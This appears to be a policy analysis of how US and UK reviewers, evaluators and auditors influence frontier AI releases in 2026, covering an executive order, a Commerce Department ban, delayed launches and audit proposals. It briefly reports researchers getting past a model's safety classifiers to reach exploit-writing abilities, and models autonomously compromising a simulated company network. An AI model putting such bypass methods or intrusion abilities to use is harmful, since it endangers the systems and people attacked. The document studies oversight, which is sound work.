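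President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The White House had abruptly postponed the signing of a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Officials were worried about models that could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber among the models that prompted the policy change.

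Under the order, officials must develop classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses these tests to decide which models the review covers. Developers can ask whether a model they are still building will qualify for the government's 30 days of early access. They can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get the model before the public, partly to help critical infrastructure operators strengthen their defences.

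IAPP reported that an earlier, unsigned draft allowed 90 days for the government's review. If a delay costs a developer $20 million a week, as in the earlier hypothetical example, the cut to 30 days lowers the maximum cost of the wait from about $257 million to $86 million.

However, the 30 days end when the model reaches the trusted partners. The order doesn't limit how long they may have the model before its public release, and OpenAI's delay in June happened during that second stage. The tests also cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

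The order's clause against mandatory licensing does not limit other legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later. Agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework, so it did not yet exist during either of the June cases.

### The ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and block the answers. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to get round those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

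At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one who worked for Anthropic in the United States. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

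The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Accounts differ on how serious this was. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* cites public reports that the method gave access to the model's unrestricted abilities, such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the method found a few minor, known flaws and that the model wrote code to exploit only one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that every other model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

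Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it had tested, so anyone with Amazon's report could check its claim. Anthropic said the Commerce Department's letter contained no details of the government's concern.

On 26 June the department let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The controls lasted 18 days, but the public went 19 days without Fable 5, so published figures for the length of the restrictions differ.

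Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and computing power for government research.

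According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes "agonising rounds of negotiation" in which Anthropic had to explain and demonstrate what its classifiers could and could not do.

The ban was binding and came after release, so it is not an example of non-binding review. But it does show how quickly a developer will change a safeguard when the change is easy and each day offline loses a lot of money. It is less clear whether the change made anyone safer. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, an attacker could use one of those, and the new classifier mainly inconveniences programmers.

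The case also weakens one reason to take part in a voluntary review, the expectation that it will protect against a later ban. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the model was still banned three days after launch.

### OpenAI's limited preview

On 24 June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and its Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

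The preview began on 26 June, the day the Commerce Department partly reopened Mythos 5. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that about 20 partners were due to get access. OpenAI said publicly only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Altman's memo described a stronger role for the government, which would approve each customer and so could block any of them, even if it had no veto over the model itself.

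OpenAI accepted the arrangement but wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. It called the preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

CAISI then tested GPT-5.6 further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, a source told Axios. OpenAI announced the public launch late on 7 July and released the models on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The White House denied giving permission, and an official told Axios that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". But OpenAI said the government's leadership had given it the go-ahead, according to *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026).

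### Why did OpenAI agree to wait?

Wanting to avoid delay does not fully explain why OpenAI agreed to the preview. No law required the company to hold GPT-5.6 back, so if that had been its only concern, it would have released the models to everyone on 26 June.

Altman told staff that a limited preview was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. That makes sense only if a full launch risked a longer delay, most likely from an order like the one Anthropic had received 12 days earlier, which was still keeping Fable 5 offline. An unnamed source said that Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*.

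Even a small risk of a ban could justify the wait. At the hypothetical $20 million a week, a 13-day delay cost about $37 million. If a ban would cost $1 billion, as in the earlier example, a developer should agree to wait whenever it thinks the chance of a ban is above 3.7%. If it expects a ban to last only 19 days and cost $54 million, it should agree only when the chance is above 68%. In late June, OpenAI couldn't have known that Anthropic's ban would be short.

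Outside observers mostly favour this explanation. De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that developers were probably calculating that resistance would do them more harm than compliance. *License To Model*, written by lawyers, describes a voluntary framework "backed by the threat of immediate imposition of export controls". Both are informed interpretations, but neither draws on evidence of what OpenAI's leaders discussed.

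OpenAI may have had other motives. It wanted a say in the framework officials were still writing, and goodwill would help. The company also gave a safety reason for a phased release. GPT-5.6 was much more capable than its predecessor, and OpenAI acknowledged that its tests could not capture every way people might misuse the model. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

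OpenAI probably entered the review mainly because it feared a ban, and its behavior during the review probably had more to do with avoiding delay. A company that has agreed to wait until officials are satisfied loses money every week it waits. Keeping experts in Washington costs much less and could shorten the wait.

### Did the models change, or only the dates?

The table shows what each company disclosed.

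| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | No change announced | Not disclosed |
| Safeguards | New classifier for Fable 5, with more false alarms | Not disclosed |
| Timing | Fable 5 offline for 19 days | Public release 13 days after the preview began |
| Users | Selected US organisations regained Mythos 5 first | About 20 partners first |

In a CNBC interview on the day of the public release, Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Smillie reported that Altman did not describe any of them. The changes could have concerned the model, its filters, or only who got access and when. Altman also had a reason to speak well of the officials, since OpenAI would need to deal with them again.

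The safeguards that OpenAI described on 26 June are weak evidence of the government's influence. The company had already spent several weeks finding and fixing weaknesses, which it would probably have done for any model this capable. But a source told Axios that talks with the administration had begun before Anthropic's models went offline, so officials may have influenced some of that work. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to publish a dated list of the changes and the reasons for them.

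The only documented change to a safeguard therefore followed a ban. The only documented effects of the request to OpenAI were changes to when the model was released and to which customers. Two cases are too few to show that requests never change a design, and these two also differed in a way that may matter as much as the legal power. Amazon's researchers had told the government about a specific flaw in Fable 5, and Anthropic knew that fixing it would help end the ban. Nobody has publicly identified a comparable flaw that held up GPT-5.6.

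The June cases may have affected later launches more than they affected the models themselves. Altman expected OpenAI's next review to be "much smoother" because the company now understood the process. Anthropic's promise of earlier access gives officials more time to raise objections while the company can still easily act on them. Both companies are adjusting in advance how they deal with reviewers, which could lead to safer designs later.

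### The secret framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the government had finished the voluntary framework by its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the cyber tests and the threshold, but not the framework. The official said the government would not necessarily "broadcast" the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified.

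Most of what outsiders know about the Trump administration's AI framework comes from unnamed sources. Sources told Axios for *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) that officials showed companies the final version at a meeting on 4 August but did not let them scan or photograph it. Attendees are essentially relying on memory. The sources also said the framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents a model causes before it is released.

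Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account, again from unnamed sources. A covered frontier model must be closed-source (its developer keeps the model itself private), have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either of the last two conditions. During the 30-day review, the model sits in high-security storage, with restrictions on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part.

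If this account is right, the framework is narrower than the order, which does not distinguish between open and closed models. A developer could avoid the review by letting anyone download its model. Few companies would give away their main product to save 30 days, so OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to do this. But companies that already publish their models would face no review, even though they cannot recall a model once people have copied it.

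Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, according to the same sources. This lets testers examine a model very similar to the one customers will use. But it has the usual drawback of a late review, and each week of delay costs the most at that point.

Secrecy especially weakens the influence reviewers gain from delay, because it hides which changes would shorten the review. Only the companies at the meeting have some idea what those changes are. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that industry figures worried firms without a briefing might not take part because they knew too little about the framework.

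The government had still not published the framework on 13 October. That day, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". That phrase fairly describes the pressure on OpenAI in June, but it is harder to tell whether it fits the framework itself, which critics have not seen.

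### How Google released Gemini 4 Argon

In autumn 2026, a day after signing the White House accord, Google announced its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, and gave access only to vetted cybersecurity experts. The company said it was also voluntarily giving the US government early access, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, an AFP story in Arab News. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reported that Google planned to use early testers' feedback to strengthen Argon's safeguards.

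Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reports that Google set no date for a wider release of Argon, which would come only after it had finished testing with government agencies and partners. If Google keeps to this plan, the government's testing works like a required sign-off, although no published rule makes it one. Google Cloud's undated *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* lists Argon among the models for government customers, so access has probably widened since.

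Under the order, the government gets a model before the trusted partners do, but Digital Trends reported that Google was still arranging the government's access while a small group of testers was already using Argon. Google may have given officials an earlier look that the press did not mention, or the framework may allow both stages at once.

It is unclear how much the government influenced Google's cautious release of Argon. Google had watched two rivals lose weeks in June, which gave it good reason to start with a small group of users and invite officials in. But Anthropic had released Mythos only to selected partners in April, before the order existed, because of the model's ability to find security flaws. Google gave a similar reason for Argon, and its competitors' example may have been enough to persuade it to limit the release. The government's influence would be clearer if Google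 had planned a full launch and then changed its mind.

### Could the government ban another model?

The threat of export controls gives developers a reason to cooperate with the voluntary review only if they think the Commerce Department would use such controls again. The White House official's statement in July that companies decide on releases suggests that it wouldn't. But that statement was about permission to launch, so it may not apply to models already on the market, as Fable 5 was when the department acted.

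According to Mondaq, the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, or treated giving someone access to a model as an export. A court might reject either interpretation, but a developer would have to obey the order before challenging it in court. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied the same day.

On 15 November the department issued a general rule on remote access to American technology. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council helped write the rule, which aims to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round existing restrictions. It covers advanced chips and servers, not AI models, so developers can't use it to predict when the government might restrict a model again.

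That uncertainty could make models safer, because a developer that cannot predict a ban may be careful about everything. But it may instead spend its effort on good relations with officials, since it doesn't know which technical changes would prevent a ban.

### CAISI's expertise and its influence

CAISI had better technical credentials for the June decisions than the White House offices that shaped them. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it access to their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

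However, CAISI had little political protection. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, reportedly because officials distrusted his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. Days after President Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, as De Mooy noted.

The order does not give CAISI a role by name. It required the officials who designed the framework to consult the head of NIST, CAISI's parent body, but it does not list NIST or the Commerce Department among those the NSA Director is to consult when deciding which models are covered.

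According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but the results had little influence on the decision to ban it. Transformer attributes the ban to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. In Transformer's view, CAISI was also only marginally involved in delaying and approving GPT-5.6.

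Some evidence suggests that CAISI played a larger role once the restrictions were in place. It tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". It also tested GPT-5.6 shortly before OpenAI announced the public launch. The results may have convinced officials that the models were safe to release, or officials may have already decided to allow the releases and used the results to justify them. A dated record of what CAISI told officials would help to distinguish the two.

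CAISI could still influence developers by telling them about flaws in their models, even if politicians ignore it. But Transformer reported that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several flaws that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found fewer flaws, or its findings may have been too sensitive to publish.

The two White House offices had the opposite combination. They obtained a limited launch by asking for it, and published no test results or criteria. A request like this works well for changing a launch date or a list of customers, because the developer can comply without a technical explanation. But to get a safer design, a reviewer has to be able to tell the developer what is wrong with the current one.

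When the government banned Fable 5, it acted on a technical finding from Amazon, while CAISI's assessment stayed private. When the FDA overrules its expert advisers, the public knows how they voted and can demand an explanation. If officials overruled CAISI in June, they would have faced no such demand, because CAISI's advice was secret.

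## Do the UK's AI institute and private evaluators change models they cannot block?

UK AISI cannot stop a release either, but it is in a stronger position than CAISI because it has a much larger budget and publishes technical reports. There is good evidence that AISI gives developers useful information before they release a model, but much weaker evidence that developers changed a model or launch date as a result.

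### Who grants access?

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on developers' goodwill, and that changing this would take new legislation. Developers therefore decide whether AISI sees a model before release, how early, and which version it sees. No law requires them to delay the release until AISI has finished its evaluation.

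Such testing began as a voluntary arrangement in both the UK and the US. AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024. Two months later, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024), OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, that were not legally binding. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the time that the US testing would help the company find and reduce risks. A developer can get that benefit from the test results without delaying a release.

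Voluntary access also lets testers study a model with its safeguards switched off, which they could not do by waiting for the public release. AISI tested OpenAI models this way for results it published in December 2026. With the public version, a tester might not be able to tell a harmless model from a dangerous one with good filters. But only the developer can supply the unguarded version, so AISI has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

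Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also need the developer's agreement, and have no government to lobby for them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) says these organisations have more expertise in advanced AI than any other kind of outside reviewer, but limited capacity. An evaluator can refuse to work on bad terms, but it then learns nothing about the model, and the developer can release the model anyway.

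Testers can learn more when the developer gives them more time, although the tests themselves can be quick. In the December results, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to complete AISI's hardest cyber exercise, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). In a week, a tester could run the exercise almost four times in a row with the slower model and almost 11 times with the faster one. The median cost per successful run was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

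Designing a test takes longer than running it. AISI's staff had planned to use this exercise for several months, but the models beat it at the first attempt, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Testers who get only a week can run their existing tests but probably cannot build a harder one. A short testing period is therefore most harmful when a new model is much more capable than the last, which is also when an outside opinion matters most.

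### How AISI lost its place in the queue

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Its sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

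The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two White House offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June. The American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before developers shared the models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. That concern is reasonable if a model can find flaws in software that American agencies use, but British testers were looking for the same dangers, and making them wait left less time to fix anything they found.

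The request changed the order of the reviews but did not forbid British testing. Even so, going later can leave AISI with no time to test a model before release. Suppose a developer plans to release a model 35 days after it is ready for testing. If US agencies use the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows, AISI has five days left. If the developer brings the launch forward by a week, AISI has none.

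Anthropic had already withheld one model from AISI. Earlier in September, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had not had access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the move Politico reported as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing. De Zoete pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had early access to some of the most capable models.

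Anthropic also said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible. According to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of Politico's story, the request meant both companies had to either withhold their models from AISI or risk displeasing the White House. In June, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to take two models offline within hours. AISI could offer expert testing and goodwill, but it could not impose a comparable loss on a company that refused it access.

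The White House dropped the request within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that the reversal followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

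Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI had gone without Mythos 5.1 since before the first report, so it lacked access to at least one model for longer than that. Its access to OpenAI's models did resume in practice. OpenAI says AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in mid-November.

AISI thus owed its return to diplomacy, not to any right to test. Its expertise may have made the British case more persuasive, but it had not protected AISI in September. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take early access for granted. They suggest that it also help private testing firms become trusted providers and do more research on problems such as tracing AI agents' actions. Both would give AISI a role that doesn't depend on early access to new models.

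### What did developers do with the findings?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the annual report of AISI's parent department, write that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. The department has an interest in showing that the institute is worth its budget. But developers also listed several of AISI's findings in their safety documents for GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and they have little reason to invent flaws in their own products.

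Developers may not fix every vulnerability that evaluators find. A developer that publishes a flaw has probably fixed or at least reduced it, because publishing it would otherwise help attackers. If so, AISI probably influenced developers mainly by giving them information, since they could make these fixes before launch and nobody has reported that they delayed a release to do so. To credit AISI with the fixes, researchers would also need to know which flaws the developers' own staff had missed.

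Pre-release testing can miss weaknesses even when everyone cooperates. AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but Amazon's researchers still found a way past them. Anthropic added a classifier in response. This is the best-documented change of 2026 to follow an outsider's finding, but the government's ban gave Anthropic a strong commercial reason to act quickly, whatever it thought of the finding.

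AISI's December results concerned a more serious ability, attacking a company network. AISI and the security company SpecterOps had built a simulated network called Zero Energy, with modern defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI gave the models only an objective, and they devised and tested their own methods.

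AISI explained the limits of the exercise. No human defenders were watching the network, some standard protections were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The simulation also left out cloud services, which most real organisations use. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

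OpenAI had been selling GPT-6.2 Astra for two weeks when AISI published these results. The company said the public version had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests than the one AISI tested, and that customers who wanted broader access had to pass an additional security review. OpenAI did not attribute these precautions to AISI's findings. It had put similar safeguards on GPT-5.6 months earlier, so it would probably have restricted a model that was better at hacking anyway.

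Delay is an unlikely explanation for the stricter safeguards, since there is no report that OpenAI postponed the launch for AISI. Publicity could have mattered only before AISI published, and only if OpenAI expected it to publish and wanted to be able to answer that the public version was safer. Information is a more plausible explanation. AISI could have told OpenAI privately how capable the model was with its safeguards off, which would have helped the company judge how strong the filters needed to be. A list of OpenAI's planned safeguards, dated before the test, would help settle the question.

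The clearest effects were on other people. The National Cyber Security Centre told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. AISI had also shared its results with the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, before he spoke to a committee of MPs on 30 November. He told them that humans must always keep control of AI, and announced a new cabinet committee on the subject, which he will chair.

AISI can therefore warn Burnham, who could ask Parliament for binding powers. So far he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A developer could still decline, and AISI's warning would have more influence if the government said what it would do then.

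### Checking the company instead of the model

Evaluators test what a model can do. An outside reviewer could also check whether the company followed its own safety framework, which Homewood and colleagues call a compliance review. Such a review does not consider whether the framework is good enough, so a company with a weak one could pass every year while a company with a demanding one could fail.

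No kind of reviewer is good at everything. The table gives the ratings that Homewood and colleagues assigned to six candidates.

| Reviewer | AI expertise | Experience of compliance reviews | Ability to protect sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluators, such as METR | High | Low | Medium |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
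| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Management consultants | Low | Low | High |

Homewood and colleagues therefore favour a combination, such as a large accounting firm that subcontracts to an evaluator. These ratings are their own judgments, and their affiliations include METR, one of the candidates.

A reviewer's findings depend on what the company shares. Organisation charts and board minutes show who is supposed to approve a release, while staff interviews, internal messages and system logs can show whether anyone actually did. Companies have a legitimate reason to limit this access, because a reviewer who sees how their security works could leak or misuse the information. Homewood and colleagues cite a case in which someone noticed a weakness during a cloud security review and later used it to access customer data at the bank Capital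 One.

Staff may also hide problems because they fear retaliation or stand to gain financially from a launch. Some rules are too vague to check at all. OpenAI's original 2023 framework, for example, described its own risk thresholds as "speculative". A reviewer can't easily show that a company broke a rule if the company is still working out what the rule means.

After the review, the company could publish nothing, announce only that the review took place, or release a summary or a detailed report. It could also tell governments and large customers more than it tells the public. The international association of nuclear power plants, for example, keeps the results of its reviews confidential, but a plant may disclose that it had one. Confidentiality encourages staff to speak openly, but it also removes public pressure to fix what the reviewer found.

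A finding that the company broke its rules matters most if the company has promised to delay certain actions until it complies. Homewood and colleagues describe three possible policies. The company could delay nothing, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. These actions could include training a model, using it internally or releasing it.

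A company that has promised to wait can avoid the delay by following its own rules. Suppose its framework requires two specialists to check the safeguards before every launch, and a reviewer discovers that the company skipped this step. If the company must hold its next model for a week to do the check, it loses $20 million, using the figure from the earlier hypothetical example. Paying two specialists to do the work on time would be far cheaper.

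But in this proposal the company writes the promise and helps to interpret it. It would choose the key areas in advance, and could choose to act on only the findings it agreed with. Homewood and colleagues also warn that a company rushing to release a model may make an inadequate fix.

The timing of reviews weakens the threat further. Homewood and colleagues outline three packages, from minimal to comprehensive. The minimal one has occasional reviews and no delays. The other two have a review every 12 months, with delays only for failures in key areas. If a company is reviewed every January and releases a model without the required checks in February, the reviewer may not notice for 11 months. By then the company may have replaced the model.

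A review before each launch would catch the problem earlier, but Homewood and colleagues expect companies to resist because it could delay the release. The timing could also improve employees' behaviour when it matters most, since they may behave better when they know a reviewer is coming and then return to their old habits.

These ideas rest mostly on experience in other industries. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees improved their performance when they expected an audit, which is a form of anticipatory change. It is not yet clear whether engineers at an AI company would respond the same way. When the paper appeared in 2025, only Anthropic and G42, another AI company, had committed to commissioning such reviews. Six developers have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of 2026, and those auditors could provide the first real evidence.

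### Can a reviewer challenge the company that pays it?

A developer that chooses its own reviewer can choose a lenient one. The reviewer also wants next year's contract, which gives it a reason to overlook a breach or describe it mildly. Homewood and colleagues think this pressure could be greatest on small firms, because one large client may provide much of their income. The problem is worse in AI because there are only a few large developers, so an evaluator that loses one cannot easily replace it.

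A firm that sells the developer other services has more business to lose. An evaluator might also have to judge its own work. If METR tested a model and then joined a compliance review of its developer, it might have to decide whether the developer had arranged adequate outside testing. Homewood and colleagues recommend choosing a reviewer that does no other paid work for the developer, but the few organisations that understand advanced models often work for developers already.

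Reputation, however, gives auditors a reason to be strict. Companies hire well-known auditors because investors and customers trust them, and an auditor that approves a dangerous company could lose that trust. This protects the public only if outsiders eventually learn that the auditor was wrong, which may never happen if the company keeps the report secret.

AISI depends on developers for access to models, though not for money. It therefore has a reason to avoid embarrassing a company that might exclude it next time, much as a paid auditor has a reason to avoid losing a client. There is no evidence that AISI has softened its findings, and its December report was unflattering to OpenAI's competitors in cyber defence and to anyone who relies on them. Still, a legal right to test models would remove the incentive to go easy on developers, which a larger budget would not do.

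Outside certification could help with some of these problems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set requirements for testing firms, and that the UK Accreditation Service, which certifies inspectors and laboratories, approve firms that meet them. This would make it harder for a developer to hire an incompetent reviewer. But the developer could still pick the most agreeable approved firm, unless someone else chose or the contract ran for several years.

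### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works alongside the developers could see a model long before AISI does and object while it is still easy to change.

Embedding evaluators in a company gives them more information, but not necessarily more power. An evaluator who may speak only to managers resembles an internal safety group. One who may also alert the board, the government or the public can give a warning that managers have to take seriously. If the company has agreed not to release a model until the evaluator has finished, the evaluator can also delay the release. A company that promises only to embed evaluators still decides whom they may warn and whether a release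 must wait for them, and it could later narrow their role, as Meta did with its privacy reviewers.

In November Amodei published a second part of the essay, which proposed principles for AI legislation. These included testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. A law could guarantee evaluators rights that a company could not withdraw when a launch became urgent.

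### Would an audit law delay a release?

Under the American audit laws and bills, a developer in a hurry will care most about whether a bad result delays a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but these duties do not make them wait for an outside review before release. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law trusts companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies ways to verify what they claim. A major aim is to produce evidence for future policies, so a bad finding may have more effect on later legislation than on a developer's next model.

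Illinois goes further in SB 315 by requiring independent compliance audits every year from 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The audits aren't tied to releases, so a company could release several models between audits. The audits could still influence those models, because a company that expects an auditor to ask for records of its safety tests has a reason to run the tests and keep the records. As with environmental reviews, however, the audits may improve the records more than the product.

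Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules, but none had become law by late November. The draft Great American AI Act would require developers to use a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's advice. Licensing might make auditors more competent without giving them more influence over developers.

Other proposals in Congress include evaluations before deployment and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, according to Tam. Together these could ensure that evaluators report before a release and that someone has the power to act on an adverse finding. If a law required only the evaluation, the developer could still release the model immediately after reading an adverse finding.

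## When does the influence hold, and do AI releases meet those conditions?

Reviewers without a veto have the most influence through delay when seven conditions hold. Some are necessary for that influence, and others only strengthen it.

| Condition | Why it matters | Is it necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| The review is hard to skip | A developer will not make a change that costs more than going round the reviewer | Yes |
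| Delay costs the developer more than the reviewer | Whoever suffers more from waiting tends to give in first | The developer must lose something; the comparison matters only if the reviewer delays on purpose |
| The length of the review depends on the design | If every design waits equally long, a safer one saves no time | Yes |
| The reviewer comes in while change is cheap | Cheap changes are worth making to save even a short delay | It helps, but at least one useful change must still be possible |
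| The reviewer's demands are predictable | Developers can change a design in advance only if they foresee the objection | It helps |
| A backstop power stands behind the review | Ignoring the reviewer becomes risky | It helps, and becomes necessary if the review is voluntary |
| The review survives attempts to weaken it | Costly delays give developers and politicians a reason to cut the review back | Only for lasting influence |

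A law can make a review hard to skip, as it did for the European Parliament's opinions. If the review is voluntary, developers need another reason not to skip it, and the most obvious candidate is fear of a binding power.

The reviewer has to be more patient than the developer only when it threatens to slow the review on purpose, because honest testing takes the extra weeks anyway.

All seven conditions concern delay. A reviewer who supplies information needs only access to the model and a developer who wants to fix what the reviewer finds.

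### How much does a month's wait cost?

AI companies overtake each other so often that a month can be much of the time a new model spends in first place. Epoch AI, a research group, combines measurements of language models into a single index of their ability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for as long as four months. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

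A developer that has to hold back a finished model for 30 days while its rivals keep to their own schedules loses about 61% of a typical 49-day lead. The same wait would have taken only about 8% of GPT-4's lead, so a week's delay seems to matter much more to developers now than it did in 2023.

The 61% is a rough upper estimate of the commercial harm. It assumes that the government uses all 30 days, that the developer could otherwise have released the model immediately, and that no rival has to wait too. It also assumes that only first place has commercial value, although customers may stay with a slightly weaker model because it is cheaper or because they have built their software around it. The harm could still be higher than 61%, because half of the leads were shorter than seven weeks and a 30-day wait could wipe out the shortest ones entirely.

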